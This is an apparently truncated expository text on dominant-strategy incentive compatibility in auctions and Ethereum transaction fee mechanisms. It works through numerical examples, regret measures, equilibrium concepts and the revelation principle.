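In a first-price auction that breaks ties in Ana's favour, her valuation is $10. If the highest rival bid is $4, she loses with any lower bid, so her best bid is $4, which gives her a payoff of $6. If the highest rival bid is $7, her best bid is $7, which gives her a payoff of $3. No bid is best in both cases, so σ(10) does not exist and the auction is not DSIC. The tie rule only keeps the numbers round. If Ana had to beat her rivals by a cent, her best bids would be $4.01 and $7.01.

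Gafni and Yaish argue more briefly that the first-price auction fails because a winner may be able to lower her bid and still win. That is enough under their definition of DSIC, which requires the truthful bid to be best. Under the broader definition, it rules out only σ(v) = v. The second combination of rival bids rules out every other function of the valuation, such as bidding three quarters or nine tenths of it.

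The uniform-price auction charges all winners the highest rejected bid, which is awkward on a blockchain because the ledger doesn't record rejected bids. Basu, Easley and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Functional Fee Market for Cryptocurrencies*, therefore proposed charging everyone in a block the lowest bid included in it. The two prices are often close, but the change eliminates the dominant strategy.

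Suppose there are two copies of the book, so the two highest bidders win. Ana's valuation is still $10, and she again wins ties. The table shows her utility in dollars.

| Ana's bid | Winners pay lowest accepted bid, rivals bid $8 and $4 | Winners pay lowest accepted bid, rivals bid $9 and $7 | Winners pay highest rejected bid, rivals bid $8 and $4 | Winners pay highest rejected bid, rivals bid $9 and $7 |
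|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| $7 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| $10 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

When winners pay the lowest accepted bid, Ana's only best bid is $4 against the first pair of rivals and $7 against the second, so no single σ can give her best bid against both pairs. When winners pay the highest rejected bid, $10 is best against both. The results differ because, under the lowest-accepted-bid rule, Ana's own bid can be the lowest accepted one and so set her price. Basu and colleagues point out that any bidder could be in that position, and nobody knows in advance who will be.

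Lavi and colleagues proposed another mechanism, the monopolistic price, in which everyone in the block pays the lowest included bid and the producer chooses how many transactions to include to raise the most money. If Ana, Ben and Cleo bid 10, 8 and 3 for places in a block, the producer could collect 10 from Ana alone, 16 from Ana and Ben at 8 each, or 9 from all three at 3 each. The producer therefore includes Ana and Ben, and Ana's utility is 2.

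If Ana bids 2.67 instead, the bids are 8, 3 and 2.67. The producer could collect 8 from Ben alone, 6 from Ben and Cleo, or 8.01 from all three, so it includes everyone at 2.67, and Ana's utility rises to 7.33. But if Ben had bid 10, a block with only his transaction would raise more than the 8.01 from all three, and Ana would have to bid just over 5 to be included. Her best bid is about 2.67 when Ben bids 8 and about 5 when he bids 10. Since no single bid is best in both cases, the mechanism is not DSIC.

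The two situations can also differ in something other than bids that the bidder can't see, such as the producer's side income from including a transaction. If the rules let producers choose their most profitable block, that income can push a user's best bid below the base fee while every other user's bid stays the same. The base-fee mechanism loses the DSIC property in this way in the analysis by Bahrani and colleagues.

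### Near misses

A refutation can rest on a loss of several dollars or a fraction of a cent. To tell them apart, define the shortfall of σ as the largest utility gain that any bidder could get by departing from it:

max [ uᵢ(b; v, b₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(σ(v); v, b₋ᵢ) ],

where the maximum runs over all bidders i, valuations v, alternative bids b and combinations of rival bids b₋ᵢ. The shortfall is zero exactly when σ is dominant. Research on auctions designed by machine learning usually calls such gains regret. *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (2026), for example, measures violations of DSIC by "ex-post regret", where "ex post" means that the gain is calculated with the other bids already fixed.

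In the table above, truthful bidding under the lowest-accepted-bid rule costs Ana $4 against rivals who bid $8 and $4, because she gets $2 instead of $6. Against rivals who bid $9 and $7, it costs her $2. In each case, the loss equals the gap between the two rival bids.

Basu and colleagues show that when a block has K places, a user can gain at most the gap between the (K − 1)th and Kth highest rival bids by bidding untruthfully. A truthful winner pays at most the (K − 1)th highest rival bid, and no user can win for less than the Kth highest. If a block has 300 places and these two rival bids are 7.02 and 7.00, the user can gain at most 0.02.

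Roughgarden calls the auction "approximately DSIC" in this sense when the lowest included bid and the highest excluded bid are close together, as one would expect in a block with hundreds of transactions.

Unlike an exact DSIC guarantee, a claim that the auction is approximately DSIC needs an assumption about how the other bids are spread out, even when there are many bids. If 299 rivals bid 9 and thousands more bid 1, a user with a valuation of 10 pays 9 by bidding truthfully but could get in by paying 1. The shortfall as defined above covers this case, so it doesn't shrink as the number of users grows.

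Basu and colleagues assume that the other users bid truthfully and that all valuations come independently from the same distribution, with a fixed maximum. The expected gain from bidding untruthfully then goes to zero as the number of users grows. If valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and there are A active users, the expected gain is at most 1/A. If valuations range from $0 to $10 instead, the bound is one cent for 1,000 users.

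This result depends on the fixed maximum. Basu and colleagues also give a formula for the exponential distribution, which has no maximum, and in it the gain again shrinks as users join. But they seem to have counted the bids from the bottom of the list instead of the top. If the bids are counted from the top, the expected gap between the (K − 1)th and Kth highest valuations is the average valuation divided by K − 1, regardless of how many users there are. With 101 places and an average valuation of $5, the gap is five cents whether there are 200 users or 200,000. It is still small, but because the block has many places.

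A similar result holds for the monopolistic price. Lavi and colleagues used simulations and some analysis to argue that the relative gain from strategic bidding shrinks as the number of users grows. Yao (2018), in *An Incentive Analysis of some Bitcoin Fee Designs*, proved that the mechanism becomes nearly incentive compatible as that number grows, for any distribution from which users independently draw their valuations, even if they can split their bids. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021) still classifies the mechanism as not incentive compatible, which is correct under the exact definition. With three users, the gain from strategic bidding can be large, as Ana's gain of 5.33 shows.

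For mechanisms too complicated to analyse by hand, researchers estimate regret by trying out false bids. *MIRT* (2026) trains a neural network to arrange advertisements in a feed. For each advertiser selected under truthful bidding, it tests a grid of 20 alternative bids while holding the other bids fixed. It then divides the total gains by the advertisers' utility under truthful bidding. *Diffusion-Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads* (2026) approximates the payments in Myerson's formula numerically, so small errors can make a false bid profitable. In a test of one advertiser at nine valuations, the relative regret stayed below 4%.

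If the utilities are calculated exactly, such a search can underestimate the largest gain but cannot overestimate it. The most profitable bid may lie between grid points, or the search may never try the combination of rival bids that allows the largest gain. In the monopolistic-price example, a search that tried only whole-number bids for Ana would find that she gains 5 by bidding 3, but would miss the 5.33 she gains by bidding 2.67.

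## Why the others' bids must be left unrestricted

A bid is dominant only if it is best against every combination of rival bids, including combinations that no sensible rivals would submit. Excluding the foolish ones would make the condition easier to meet, but Ana can't tell which ones they are. If Ben offers $12 for the book, he may have made a mistake, or he may be willing to pay $15. People mistype numbers, leave the bidding to badly configured software, or push up a price to annoy a rival. To rule out any of Ben's possible bids, Ana has to predict something about him, and if she is wrong, her own bid might not be the best one.

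Economists also use weaker conditions that do restrict the others' behaviour, and many useful mechanisms meet only those.

### What a bidder has to assume

With a dominant strategy, Ana needs to know only the rules and her own valuation. Börgers and Li (2018), in *Strategically Simple Mechanisms*, point out that participants then don't have to think about each other's motives or rationality.

In an ex post equilibrium, each person's strategy is best whatever valuations the others have, provided the others follow their own strategies. Ana doesn't need to know how much Ben wants the book, but she has to rely on him to follow his strategy. In *As-If Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, Nagel and Saitto (2025) stress that this is a demanding condition, because participants need exact beliefs about each other's strategies, and anyone with several equally good bids must choose the one that the others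 expect.

In a Bayes–Nash equilibrium, each bidder's strategy is best only on average, over a probability distribution of valuations that all bidders assume, and only if the others follow their strategies. Ana therefore has to be right about both Ben's strategy and the distribution.

Dominant strategies form an ex post equilibrium. An ex post equilibrium is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium for any distribution, because a bid that is best in every case is also best on average. Neither statement holds in reverse.

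In an auction with one round of sealed bids, ex post equilibrium is close to dominance. If the others follow σ and could have any valuation, their bids could be anything in the range of σ, meaning the set of bids that σ recommends for some valuation. Ex post equilibrium requires σ to be a best response to all of those bids, and dominance extends the requirement to bids outside the range. If σ is truthful bidding, the two conditions are the same, because every allowed bid is a possible valuation and so lies in the range. They can differ when σ never recommends some allowed bids or when some bidders can see what others have bid.

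### Best on average: the first-price auction

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only bidders in a first-price auction, and each valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (Roughgarden, 2017) gives, as an exercise, an equilibrium for n such bidders in which everyone bids (n − 1)/n of their valuation. Ana and Ben would therefore each bid half of theirs, so σ(v) = v/2.

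To check it, let Ana's valuation be 0.8. Ben bids half his valuation, so his bid is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.5, and a bid of b from Ana beats his with probability 2b. Her expected utility is

2b · (0.8 − b).

A bid of 0.3 gives her 0.30, a bid of 0.4 gives 0.32, and a bid of 0.5 gives 0.30. She gains nothing by bidding more than 0.5, because 0.5 already beats any bid Ben would make. For a general valuation v, 2b(v − b) is zero at b = 0 and b = v, and it peaks halfway between them, at v/2. So if Ben bids half his valuation, her best reply is to bid half of hers. The same calculation applies to Ben, so the two strategies are in equilibrium.

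Ana's bid of 0.4 can still be a poor choice in a particular auction. If Ben's valuation is 1, he bids 0.5 and Ana loses, although a bid of 0.51 would have earned her 0.29. If his valuation is 0.2, he bids 0.1, and she pays 0.4 when a bid of 0.11 would have won. Ben follows his strategy in both cases, so this is not even an ex post equilibrium.

Ana's bid also depends on assumptions she may get wrong. If a third bidder of the same kind has joined without her noticing, the equilibrium bid for a valuation of 0.8 is about 0.53, and with ten bidders it is 0.72. If Ben's valuation actually lies between 0.5 and 1 and he still bids half of it, a bid of 0.4 beats him only 60% of the time and gives Ana an average payoff of 0.24, while a bid of 0.5 always wins and gives her 0.30.

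Some errors don't change Ana's best bid. If Ben bids three quarters of his valuation instead of half, her expected utility drops to about 0.21, but she still does best by bidding 0.4. However, she can't know beforehand which sort of error she is making.

### When later bidders can react

In a sealed second-price auction, Ana needs none of these assumptions. But under the same allocation and payment rules, bidders may have no dominant strategy if they bid in turn and in public. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrak (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, describe a serial second-price auction in which each bidder sees all the earlier bids. Suppose Ana bids first and her valuation is 10. The others have agreed to bid 9 if she bids exactly 10, and 0 otherwise. If she bids 10, she wins, pays 9 and has a utility of 1. If she bids 11, she wins, pays nothing and has a utility of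 10.

The others could single out any other bid for the same treatment, so no bid is dominant for Ana. The proof for the sealed auction began by holding the rival bids fixed, and here they change when hers does. What we can hold fixed is the rivals' plan for responding. Let ρ be any such plan, so that ρ(b) is the combination of bids that the others make after seeing Ana bid b. For the first bidder, the condition becomes

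uᵢ(σ(v); v, ρ(σ(v))) ≥ uᵢ(b; v, ρ(b)) for every bid b and every plan ρ.

This is why definitions of dominance for sequential mechanisms refer to the others' strategies instead of their bids. Sealed bidding is the special case in which ρ(b) is the same for every b. Bidding at different times makes no difference unless people can see the earlier bids. If Ana hands in a sealed envelope on Monday and Ben hands in his on Friday, truthful bidding is still dominant.

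Truthful bidding remains an ex post equilibrium in the serial auction. If Ben bids his valuation regardless of what he has seen, Ana's bid cannot affect his, so bidding truthfully is best for her whatever he bids. Dobzinski and colleagues describe ex post equilibrium as a way of excluding "unreasonable" plans like the one above.

Such a plan can still be rational. Suppose Ben's valuation is 8. He bids 8 whenever Ana has bid less than that. If she has bid more, he can't gain by winning, so he bids 0, except that he bids 9 if she has bid exactly 10. This plan always maximizes Ben's utility, yet it makes Ana want to bid 11. She can rely on her truthful bid only if Ben happens to choose the bid she expects when he has nothing to gain or lose.

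Nagel and Saitto apply this point to online auctions, where people arrive at different times. To keep truthful bidding dominant, a platform would have to hide everything about earlier bids. Auction sites such as eBay instead show the losing bids and hide the current highest one. A newcomer then can't be sure that the highest bid exceeds her valuation, so she still has a reason to bid truthfully. If the site also showed her the highest bid, and it exceeded her valuation, any losing bid would be as good as any other.

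Nagel and Saitto call the eBay format an "as-if dominant strategy" mechanism. Each participant has a strategy that would be dominant if the others could not react to what they see, and every combination of such strategies is an ex post equilibrium. An ex post equilibrium alone can predict behaviour poorly. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a dollar, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. In the standard equilibrium, the first player demands the whole dollar and the second accepts. But the second player would lose nothing by refusing, so the game fails the as-if test.

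Some mechanisms keep their dominant strategies even when bidders can see and react to earlier bids. If a shop has plenty of copies of the book at $6, Ben can't change Ana's price or her chance of getting one, even if he watches her first. The usual definitions treat the bids for a block as simultaneous, but on a blockchain many transactions wait in a public pool where later users can react to them. A DSIC proof for a transaction fee mechanism therefore doesn't cover users who wait and respond, unless later bids can't affect an earlier user's price or chance of inclusion, as in the shop.

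### The base-fee mechanism in a crowded block

The base-fee mechanism resembles that shop as long as the block has room. Roughgarden stated exactly what this requires. Let r be the base fee and μ the producer's cost of including a transaction, both per unit of gas. The strategy σ(v) = min{r + μ, v} is dominant if two conditions hold:

- all the transactions whose valuations are at least r + μ fit into the block;
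- nobody bids more than their valuation.

Suppose a block has two places, the base fee is 20 and μ = 0. Ana's valuation is 30, Ben's is 25 and Cleo's is 12. Only Ana and Ben value a place at 20 or more, so the first condition holds, and σ recommends bids of 20, 20 and 12.

Suppose Ben bids his full 25. He pays 5 more than he had to, but Ana still gets a place for 20 and has a utility of 10. Now suppose Cleo bids 40. Three transactions cover the base fee, and the producer includes Ben's and Cleo's because they offer tips of 5 and 20. Ana's bid of 20 gets her nothing, while a bid of 25.01 would have got her a place and a utility of 4.99. Her best bid is 20 if Cleo bids 12, and just over 25 if Cleo bids 40. No single bid is best in both cases, so without the two conditions the mechanism isn't DSIC.

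Cleo's bid is foolish, since she pays 40 for a place worth 12 to her. The second condition excludes bids like hers. If nobody bids above their valuation, everyone who bids 20 or more also values a place at 20 or more, and by the first condition there is room for all of them. Ben's bid of 25 is outside the range of σ too, but the theorem allows it because it doesn't exceed his valuation. The guarantee is therefore weaker than dominance, but it doesn't require the other bidders to follow σ.

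The first condition can fail even when every user bids sensibly. If Cleo's valuation were 28, three users would want two places at a price of 20, and they would have to outbid each other with tips. Roughgarden notes that the mechanism is a first-price auction when the base fee is zero.

Two years later, Bahrani and colleagues defined the crowded case by bids instead of valuations. In their version, the base fee is excessively low if the transactions that bid at least the base fee don't all fit. Cleo's bid of 40 is then enough to make the block over-demanded, so no separate condition about overbidding is needed. The newer version also allows for harmless overbidding. If Ben stayed out and Cleo bid 40, there would be room for both her and Ana, and 20 would still be Ana's best bid. This version is also easier to check, because anyone watching the pool can count bids but not valuations. In both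 versions, however, a user has to predict whether the block will have room to know whether min{r + μ, v} is her best bid.

That prediction is usually easy. Chung and colleagues counted 256,595 Ethereum blocks between January 1 and February 5, 2024, and found that 5,840 of them, about 2.3%, used more than 99.9% of the gas limit. The base fee keeps the average block about half full, so these full blocks would have accounted for roughly twice that share of all gas use, about 4.5%. Congestion also tends to come when users are in a hurry, and Chung and colleagues mention sharp price movements and launches of digital collectibles.

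More recent figures are less direct. *Boost+* (2026) measured how much of the gas limit each block used from January 2025 to June 2026. The monthly median stayed between 45.0% and 48.4%, and in every month at least three quarters of blocks were less than 68% full. This is consistent with congestion being uncommon, but it does not give the share of blocks that were full. Blocks have also grown since the 2024 count. *Price Elasticity of Gas Demand on L1 and L2* (2026) reports that Ethereum's target has doubled from 15 million to 30 million gas per block. Larger blocks don't necessarily mean fewer full ones, because the base fee falls until demand fills about half of the new space.

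### What bidders gain from dominance

Suppose again that Ana's valuation is 0.8 and that her rival Ben's is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. In the first-price equilibrium, her expected utility is 0.32. In a second-price auction with truthful bidding, she wins when Ben's valuation is below 0.8 and pays that valuation, which also gives her 0.32 on average, so having a dominant strategy doesn't raise her expected utility here. But to choose her bid in the first-price auction, she has to know how many rivals she has, how their valuations are distributed and how they turn valuations into bids, whereas in the second-price auction she can bid 0.8 without knowing any of this.

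The two auctions also differ in how much she would gain from seeing Ben's bid. In the first-price auction, she could always win by bidding slightly more than he did. She would pay 0.25 on average and expect a utility of about 0.55, so the information is worth 0.23 to her. Ben would have good reason to hide his bid, and both might spend money, she to discover it and he to keep it secret. In a sealed second-price auction, seeing Ben's bid could not help her choose a better bid.

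The seller benefits from dominance too, because she can work out who should win and at what price without knowing what the bidders believe about each other. But dominance also limits what a platform can show its users, and Dobzinski and colleagues prove that it can require exponentially more communication than ex post equilibrium.

As a compromise, Börgers and Li call a mechanism strategically simple if a participant's best choice may depend on what she believes the others want, but not on what she believes about their beliefs. All dominant-strategy mechanisms are strategically simple, and so are many others, including some that give the designer more flexibility in voting and in trade between one buyer and one seller.

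### Should an uncertain designer insist on it?

Bidders like dominance because they don't have to forecast each other's bids, but it is less obvious that a seller who cares only about revenue should insist on it. The debate began with the economist Robert Wilson, who criticized applied game theory for relying on facts that are supposedly common knowledge, such as the distribution of valuations. A fact is common knowledge if everybody knows it, knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. A designer who accepts this criticism wants rules that work whatever the participants believe about each other.

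Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris (2005) studied a designer who wants a particular outcome for each combination of valuations. They showed that if truthful reporting must be an equilibrium whatever the participants believe, it must be an ex post equilibrium. With private valuations and one round of sealed reports, truthful reporting must therefore be a dominant strategy.

But a seller who wants revenue doesn't have to tie the outcome to valuations alone. She could also ask bidders what they believe and let the price depend on their answers. Chung and Ely's *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms* (2007) observed that researchers had responded to Wilson by restricting themselves to dominant-strategy mechanisms, with little theory to justify the restriction. It wasn't clear that the best mechanism for a seller who can't rely on common knowledge would be a simple one.

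Chung and Ely's justification for dominant-strategy mechanisms assumes a seller who can estimate how valuations are distributed but has no reliable information about the bidders' beliefs. She judges each mechanism by its expected revenue under the worst possible beliefs, an approach called maxmin. Chung and Ely showed that, under a condition on the distribution, no mechanism does better by this measure than the best dominant-strategy one. A mechanism that exploits beliefs can earn more when the bidders hold suitable beliefs, but not in the worst case. In *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, Chen and Li (2018) found a condition under which the result extends beyond the sale of a single item.

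Tilman Börgers replied with an argument about side bets in *(No) foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms* (2017). Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction, and Ana thinks there is a 70% chance that Cleo will bid more than $5, while Ben thinks the chance is 40%. The seller invites them to stake $1 each, pays $1.80 to whoever is right, and keeps $0.20. Ana expects to gain 0.7 × $1.80 − $1 = $0.26, and Ben expects to gain 0.6 × $1.80 − $1 = $0.08, so both accept. If they had agreed about the odds, at least one of them would have refused, and the seller would have earned only the auction revenue.

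The auction with the bet therefore never earns the seller less than the plain auction and sometimes earns more. *Undominated Mechanisms* (Börgers, Li and Wang, 2024) reports that when beliefs need not come from a common prior distribution, every dominant-strategy mechanism is dominated in this sense by another mechanism. Both results can be true because maxmin compares mechanisms only by their worst case, in which nobody bets.

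This is a good objection to the claim that uncertainty about beliefs is enough to make dominance the seller's best choice, but a much weaker objection to dominance itself. The extra revenue comes from bidders who disagree and are willing to bet on their disagreement. To decide whether to accept the bet, they have to make forecasts they would not need under dominance.

Börgers and colleagues object more broadly that maxmin can favour a mechanism even when another is at least as good in every case and better in some. In their example, which needs no side bets, two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller doesn't know how the two valuations are related. Among standard dominant-strategy auctions, a second-price auction with a certain random reserve price guarantees the most revenue. If both bidders value the item at 0.3, the reserve is low enough for a sale 40% of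 the time, so the expected revenue is 0.12. An alternative auction gives each bidder a 40% chance of buying at 0.3, which raises 0.24. It changes nothing when the bids differ, and truthful bidding is still dominant.

Later papers also give worst-case justifications for dominance. Bachrach, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* that for a seller with limited information about the distribution of valuations, a second-price auction, with or without a random reserve, can match the best revenue guarantee of any mechanism in which truthful bidding is a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. *Auctioning Multiple Goods without Priors* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for a seller who wants to limit her regret, meaning the difference between what she could have earned and what she did earn. *Knowledge-Based Mechanisms* (2026) extends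 the approach to votes between two alternatives and shows that, under a regularity condition, generalized majority voting is best by the worst-case criterion. All three results depend on this criterion, so a designer who doesn't accept it needs another reason to insist on dominance.

### When a bidder's value depends on what others know

The case for dominance has so far assumed private valuations. Suppose instead that Ana and Ben are dealers who want to resell the book. Each has examined it and made an estimate, and each would learn something from the other's. Say the book's value to each dealer is their own estimate plus half of the other's. Economists call such valuations interdependent.

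A version of the second-price auction can still reward honesty. The dealers report their estimates, and the higher report wins. The winner pays one and a half times the other dealer's report, which is what the book would be worth to the winner if both estimates equaled that report. If Ana's estimate is $10 and Ben's is $6, the book is worth $13 to her, and she wins it for $9. If Ben honestly reports any estimate e, Ana's gain from winning is 10 + e/2 − 3e/2 = 10 − e. This is positive exactly when her estimate is higher than his, which is also when an honest report wins. Honest reporting is therefore an ex post equilibrium.

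It is not dominant, however. Suppose Ben reports $9, so that Ana pays $13.50 if she wins. If $9 is his real estimate, the book is worth $14.50 to her, and she should want to win. If his real estimate is $2, the book is worth only $11 to her, and she loses $2.50 by winning. She would have to report more than $9 in the first case and less than $9 in the second, without knowing which case she is in. With private valuations, Ben's report affected only whether Ana won and what she paid. Here it is also her evidence of what the book is worth, so it matters to her whether the report is true.

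Even a posted price fails this test. At a price of $12, Ana should buy if Ben's estimate is above $4 and decline if it is below, but she can't tell which from her own information. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, note that the known generalizations of Vickrey's auction reward truthful reports and give the item to the right bidder, but generally don't provide dominant strategies either.

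Ex post equilibrium is therefore the usual target when valuations are interdependent. *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms* (Yamashita and Zhu, 2017) extends the worst-case argument for dominance to ex post mechanisms in some of these settings, including standard models in which each bidder's private information is a single number, as it is for the two dealers.

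## Converting a recommended strategy into truthful bidding: the revelation principle

If valuations are private and an auction is DSIC with some bidding strategy σ, the seller can always convert it into an auction in which bidders do best to report their valuations. Take the sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays twice the second-highest bid. The dominant bid there is half the bidder's valuation, so Ana, Ben and Cleo, who value the book at $10, $8 and $3, all have to remember to halve their figures. The seller can do the halving instead:

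1. Collect a reported valuation from each bidder. Here the reports are $10, $8 and $3.
2. Apply σ to each report, which gives bids of $5, $4 and $1.50.
3. Run the original auction on those bids. Ana wins and pays twice $4, or $8.

For the bidders, this is a second-price auction, because the highest report wins and the winner pays the second-highest report. The example comes from Brown University's course notes, *Mechanism Design and the Revelation Principle* (2025). Bahrani and colleagues call the added layer an "outer wrapper", and by the revelation principle, such a wrapper always works.

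The conversion helps people who would have bid their valuations anyway. If all three bidders did this in the original auction, Ana would win and pay $16 for a book worth $10 to her. After the conversion, she would win with the same bids and pay $8. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, count this among the advantages of truthful mechanisms. In other mechanisms, a few people who tell the truth against their own interest can cause a bad outcome.

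### Why truthful reporting is dominant

Suppose Ana's valuation is v and she considers reporting some other figure w. The others report whatever they like, and the wrapper turns their reports into a combination of bids b₋ᵢ. If Ana reports v, the wrapper bids σ(v) for her, and if she reports w, it bids σ(w). Because σ is dominant in the original mechanism,

uᵢ(σ(v); v, b₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(σ(w); v, b₋ᵢ).

The left side is Ana's utility from reporting truthfully and the right side is her utility from lying. The inequality holds for every v, every w and every set of reports by the others, so truthful reporting is dominant. Ana could already have bid σ(w) in the original mechanism, where it would not have helped her either.

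If everyone reports truthfully, the original mechanism receives the same bids as it would from people following σ. The same people therefore win and make the same payments, and Nisan's statement of the principle includes the result about payments. The proof also covers mechanisms that make random choices, if u is expected utility, and mechanisms that recommend a different strategy to each participant, as long as the wrapper applies each participant's strategy to their own report.

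If a mechanism has several dominant strategies, its wrapped versions can differ. At a posted price of $6, one version would sell the book to someone who values it at exactly $6 and another would not. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore state their theorem separately for each selection of dominant strategies.

### The proof uses only the range of σ

The proof needs less than full dominance. The wrapper submits only bids in the range of σ, so Ana can choose only among those bids and faces only those bids from her rivals. The wrapped mechanism is truthful exactly when σ(v) is her best bid under these two restrictions.

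Some strategies form an ex post equilibrium without being dominant. Nisan proves that with private valuations, the strategies in any ex post equilibrium become dominant once each participant can choose only actions in the range of their own strategy. A wrapper imposes that restriction, so it turns an ex post equilibrium into a mechanism in which truthful bidding is a dominant strategy.

The serial second-price auction, in which each bidder sees the earlier bids, is an example. Truthful bidding is an ex post equilibrium there but not dominant. If Ana's valuation is 10, the others might plan to bid high only if she bids exactly 10. σ recommends that each later bidder plan to bid their valuation whatever the earlier bids were. A wrapper would collect a sealed report from everyone and carry out these plans. No report by Ben could make it bid high only if Ana bids 10, so she can safely report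 the truth. The result is the ordinary sealed second-price auction.

The same conversion works for auctions with many rounds. In a Japanese auction, which Brown University uses as an example, the price climbs and bidders drop out until one is left. Suppose the price climbs smoothly and the winner pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. The recommended plan is to stay in until the price reaches your valuation. A wrapper that follows this plan on every bidder's behalf again produces a second-price auction.

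The restriction does not help when valuations are interdependent, as with the two dealers who each learn something about the book from the other's estimate. Honest reporting was already an ex post equilibrium there, and every possible report was already in the range of σ, so a wrapper would leave the auction unchanged. Ben could still mislead Ana about the book's value by making a false report.

Because the test for the wrapped mechanism is weaker, passing it does not show that σ was dominant, or even an equilibrium, in the original. For example, σ could recommend that everybody bid zero in a first-price auction with random tie-breaking. The wrapped version ignores the reports and gives the book away by lottery, so truthful reporting is dominant. But in the original auction, if the others bid zero, Ana would win for certain by bidding one cent. Proving that the original mechanism is DSIC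 therefore requires checking the bids that σ never recommends.

### From the base-fee mechanism to the tipless mechanism

Ethereum's base-fee mechanism illustrates this difference. Its recommended strategy is σ(v) = min{r + μ, v}, where r is the base fee and μ is the producer's cost of including a transaction, both per unit of gas. Suppose r = 20, μ = 2, and Ana, Ben and Cleo have equal-sized transactions worth 30, 25 and 12 per unit of gas to them. They report these values, and the wrapper bids 22, 22 and 12 for them.

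To see what happens to these bids, we need the definition in Roughgarden's paper. The producer should choose a set of transactions that fits in the block and maximizes the sum of

(bₜ − r − μ) · sₜ,

where bₜ is a transaction's bid per unit and sₜ is its size. An included transaction pays its bid, of which the protocol destroys r and the producer keeps the rest. Now let cₜ be the reported valuation, so that the wrapper bids bₜ = min{r + μ, cₜ}. There are two cases:

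- If cₜ is below r + μ, the bid is cₜ and the transaction's term in the sum is negative. The producer leaves it out, as with Cleo's, whose term is −10 per unit.
- If cₜ is at least r + μ, the bid is exactly r + μ and the term is zero. If the producer includes the transaction, its creator pays r + μ. Ana and Ben would each pay 22, with 20 destroyed and 2 going to the producer.

The tipless mechanism fixes the tip at δ, treats a cap of cₜ as a bid of min{r + δ, cₜ}, and accepts only bids of r + δ. If δ = μ and we treat the cap as the reported valuation, it therefore has the same eligible transactions, price and amount destroyed as the wrapped base-fee mechanism.

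The eligible transactions all contribute zero to the producer's sum, so any selection of them maximizes it, including an empty block. Roughgarden's definition of the base-fee mechanism doesn't specify how to break these ties. In the tipless mechanism, the producer must fill as much of the block as possible, ignoring the caps. If we add this rule to the base-fee mechanism before wrapping it, we get the tipless mechanism with δ = μ.

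The rule must ignore the reported valuations as well as the bids, because the producer might be able to see that Ana reported 30 and Ben 25 even though the wrapper bid 22 for both.

Roughgarden mentions that the fixed tip could be slightly higher than μ, which would give the producer a positive reason to fill the block. But the derivation works only when the two are equal. Suppose the tip is 3, so the wrapper bids min{23, v}. If a user reports 22.50, the wrapper bids 22.50, which more than covers the base fee and the producer's cost. If there is room, the user gets in and pays 22.50, but could have got in for less by reporting 22.10. The tipless mechanism with a tip of 3 avoids this problem by rejecting every bid below 23.

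Bahrani and colleagues set μ to zero and let users bid for a whole transaction. In their notation, the payment changes from bₜ in the base-fee mechanism to min{bₜ, r · sₜ} in the tipless one. The tipless payment rule applies their recommended strategy to the user's bid, as the wrapper would.

Ethereum's transaction format comes close to doing this too. Roughgarden points out in a footnote that a user who sets the cap to their valuation and the tip to μ bids exactly min{r + μ, v}. But the user can also choose a different tip, which matters in a crowded block. Suppose Cleo's transaction is worth 28 instead of 12 and the block has only two places. The wrapper bids 22 for all three users, and the tie-breaking rule leaves Cleo out. Under the base-fee mechanism, she could raise her tip to bid 22.01. Her transaction would then contribute a positive amount to the producer's sum, so she would get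 a place and a utility of 5.99. In the tipless mechanism, the protocol treats a report of either 28 or 1,000 as a bid of 22.

The conversion makes a bid of 22.01 impossible because it is outside the range of σ. Truthful reporting is therefore dominant in the tipless mechanism in every block, while the guarantee for σ in the base-fee mechanism holds only under extra conditions.

### The Bayesian version needs to know more

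A wrapper can also simulate a Bayes–Nash equilibrium. In a first-price auction between Ana and Ben, with valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1, each bids half their valuation in equilibrium. The wrapped auction therefore gives the book to whoever reports the higher valuation and charges the winner half of that report. Roughgarden describes this in the Barbados lectures as a pact in which the bidder reports a true valuation and the auctioneer bids as that bidder would in equilibrium.

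Reporting w in the wrapped auction has the same effect as bidding w/2 in the original. If Ben reports truthfully, Ana therefore does best on average by reporting truthfully too, but not in every case. The conversion preserves the type of equilibrium, so converting a Bayes–Nash equilibrium generally gives a mechanism that is truthful only in the Bayes–Nash sense.

The designer also has to know how the valuations are distributed. Suppose the wrapper halves every report because its designer thought that valuations lay between 0 and 1, but Ben's valuation lies between 0.5 and 1. If Ana knows Ben's range and her own valuation is 0.8, she does better to report 1. Roughgarden points out that a seller can run a first-price auction without knowing the distribution, but has to know it to run the auction that simulates the first-price auction. Dasgupta and colleagues had the same reservation about mechanisms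 based on expected utility, because the planner has to know what probabilities the participants assign to each other's characteristics, and the right mechanism usually changes with those probabilities.

When σ is a dominant strategy, it involves no such probabilities. In the auction that charges twice the second-highest bid, a seller can halve every report without knowing anything about the bidders. The wrapper may still need facts about the rules or the setting. For the base-fee mechanism, it needs the base fee, which anyone can calculate from earlier blocks, and the producer's cost μ. Roughgarden assumes that μ is the same for all producers and that users know it. If producers' costs varied and users couldn't observe them, users couldn't follow a recommendation to bid min{r + μ, v}.

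Researchers have also applied the Bayesian version to blockchains. *Revisiting the Primitives of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Ganesh, Thomas and Weinberg, 2024) describes a mechanism by Gafni and Yaish for users who arrive over time as "essentially the revelation principle applied to a first-price auction".

### What the principle is for

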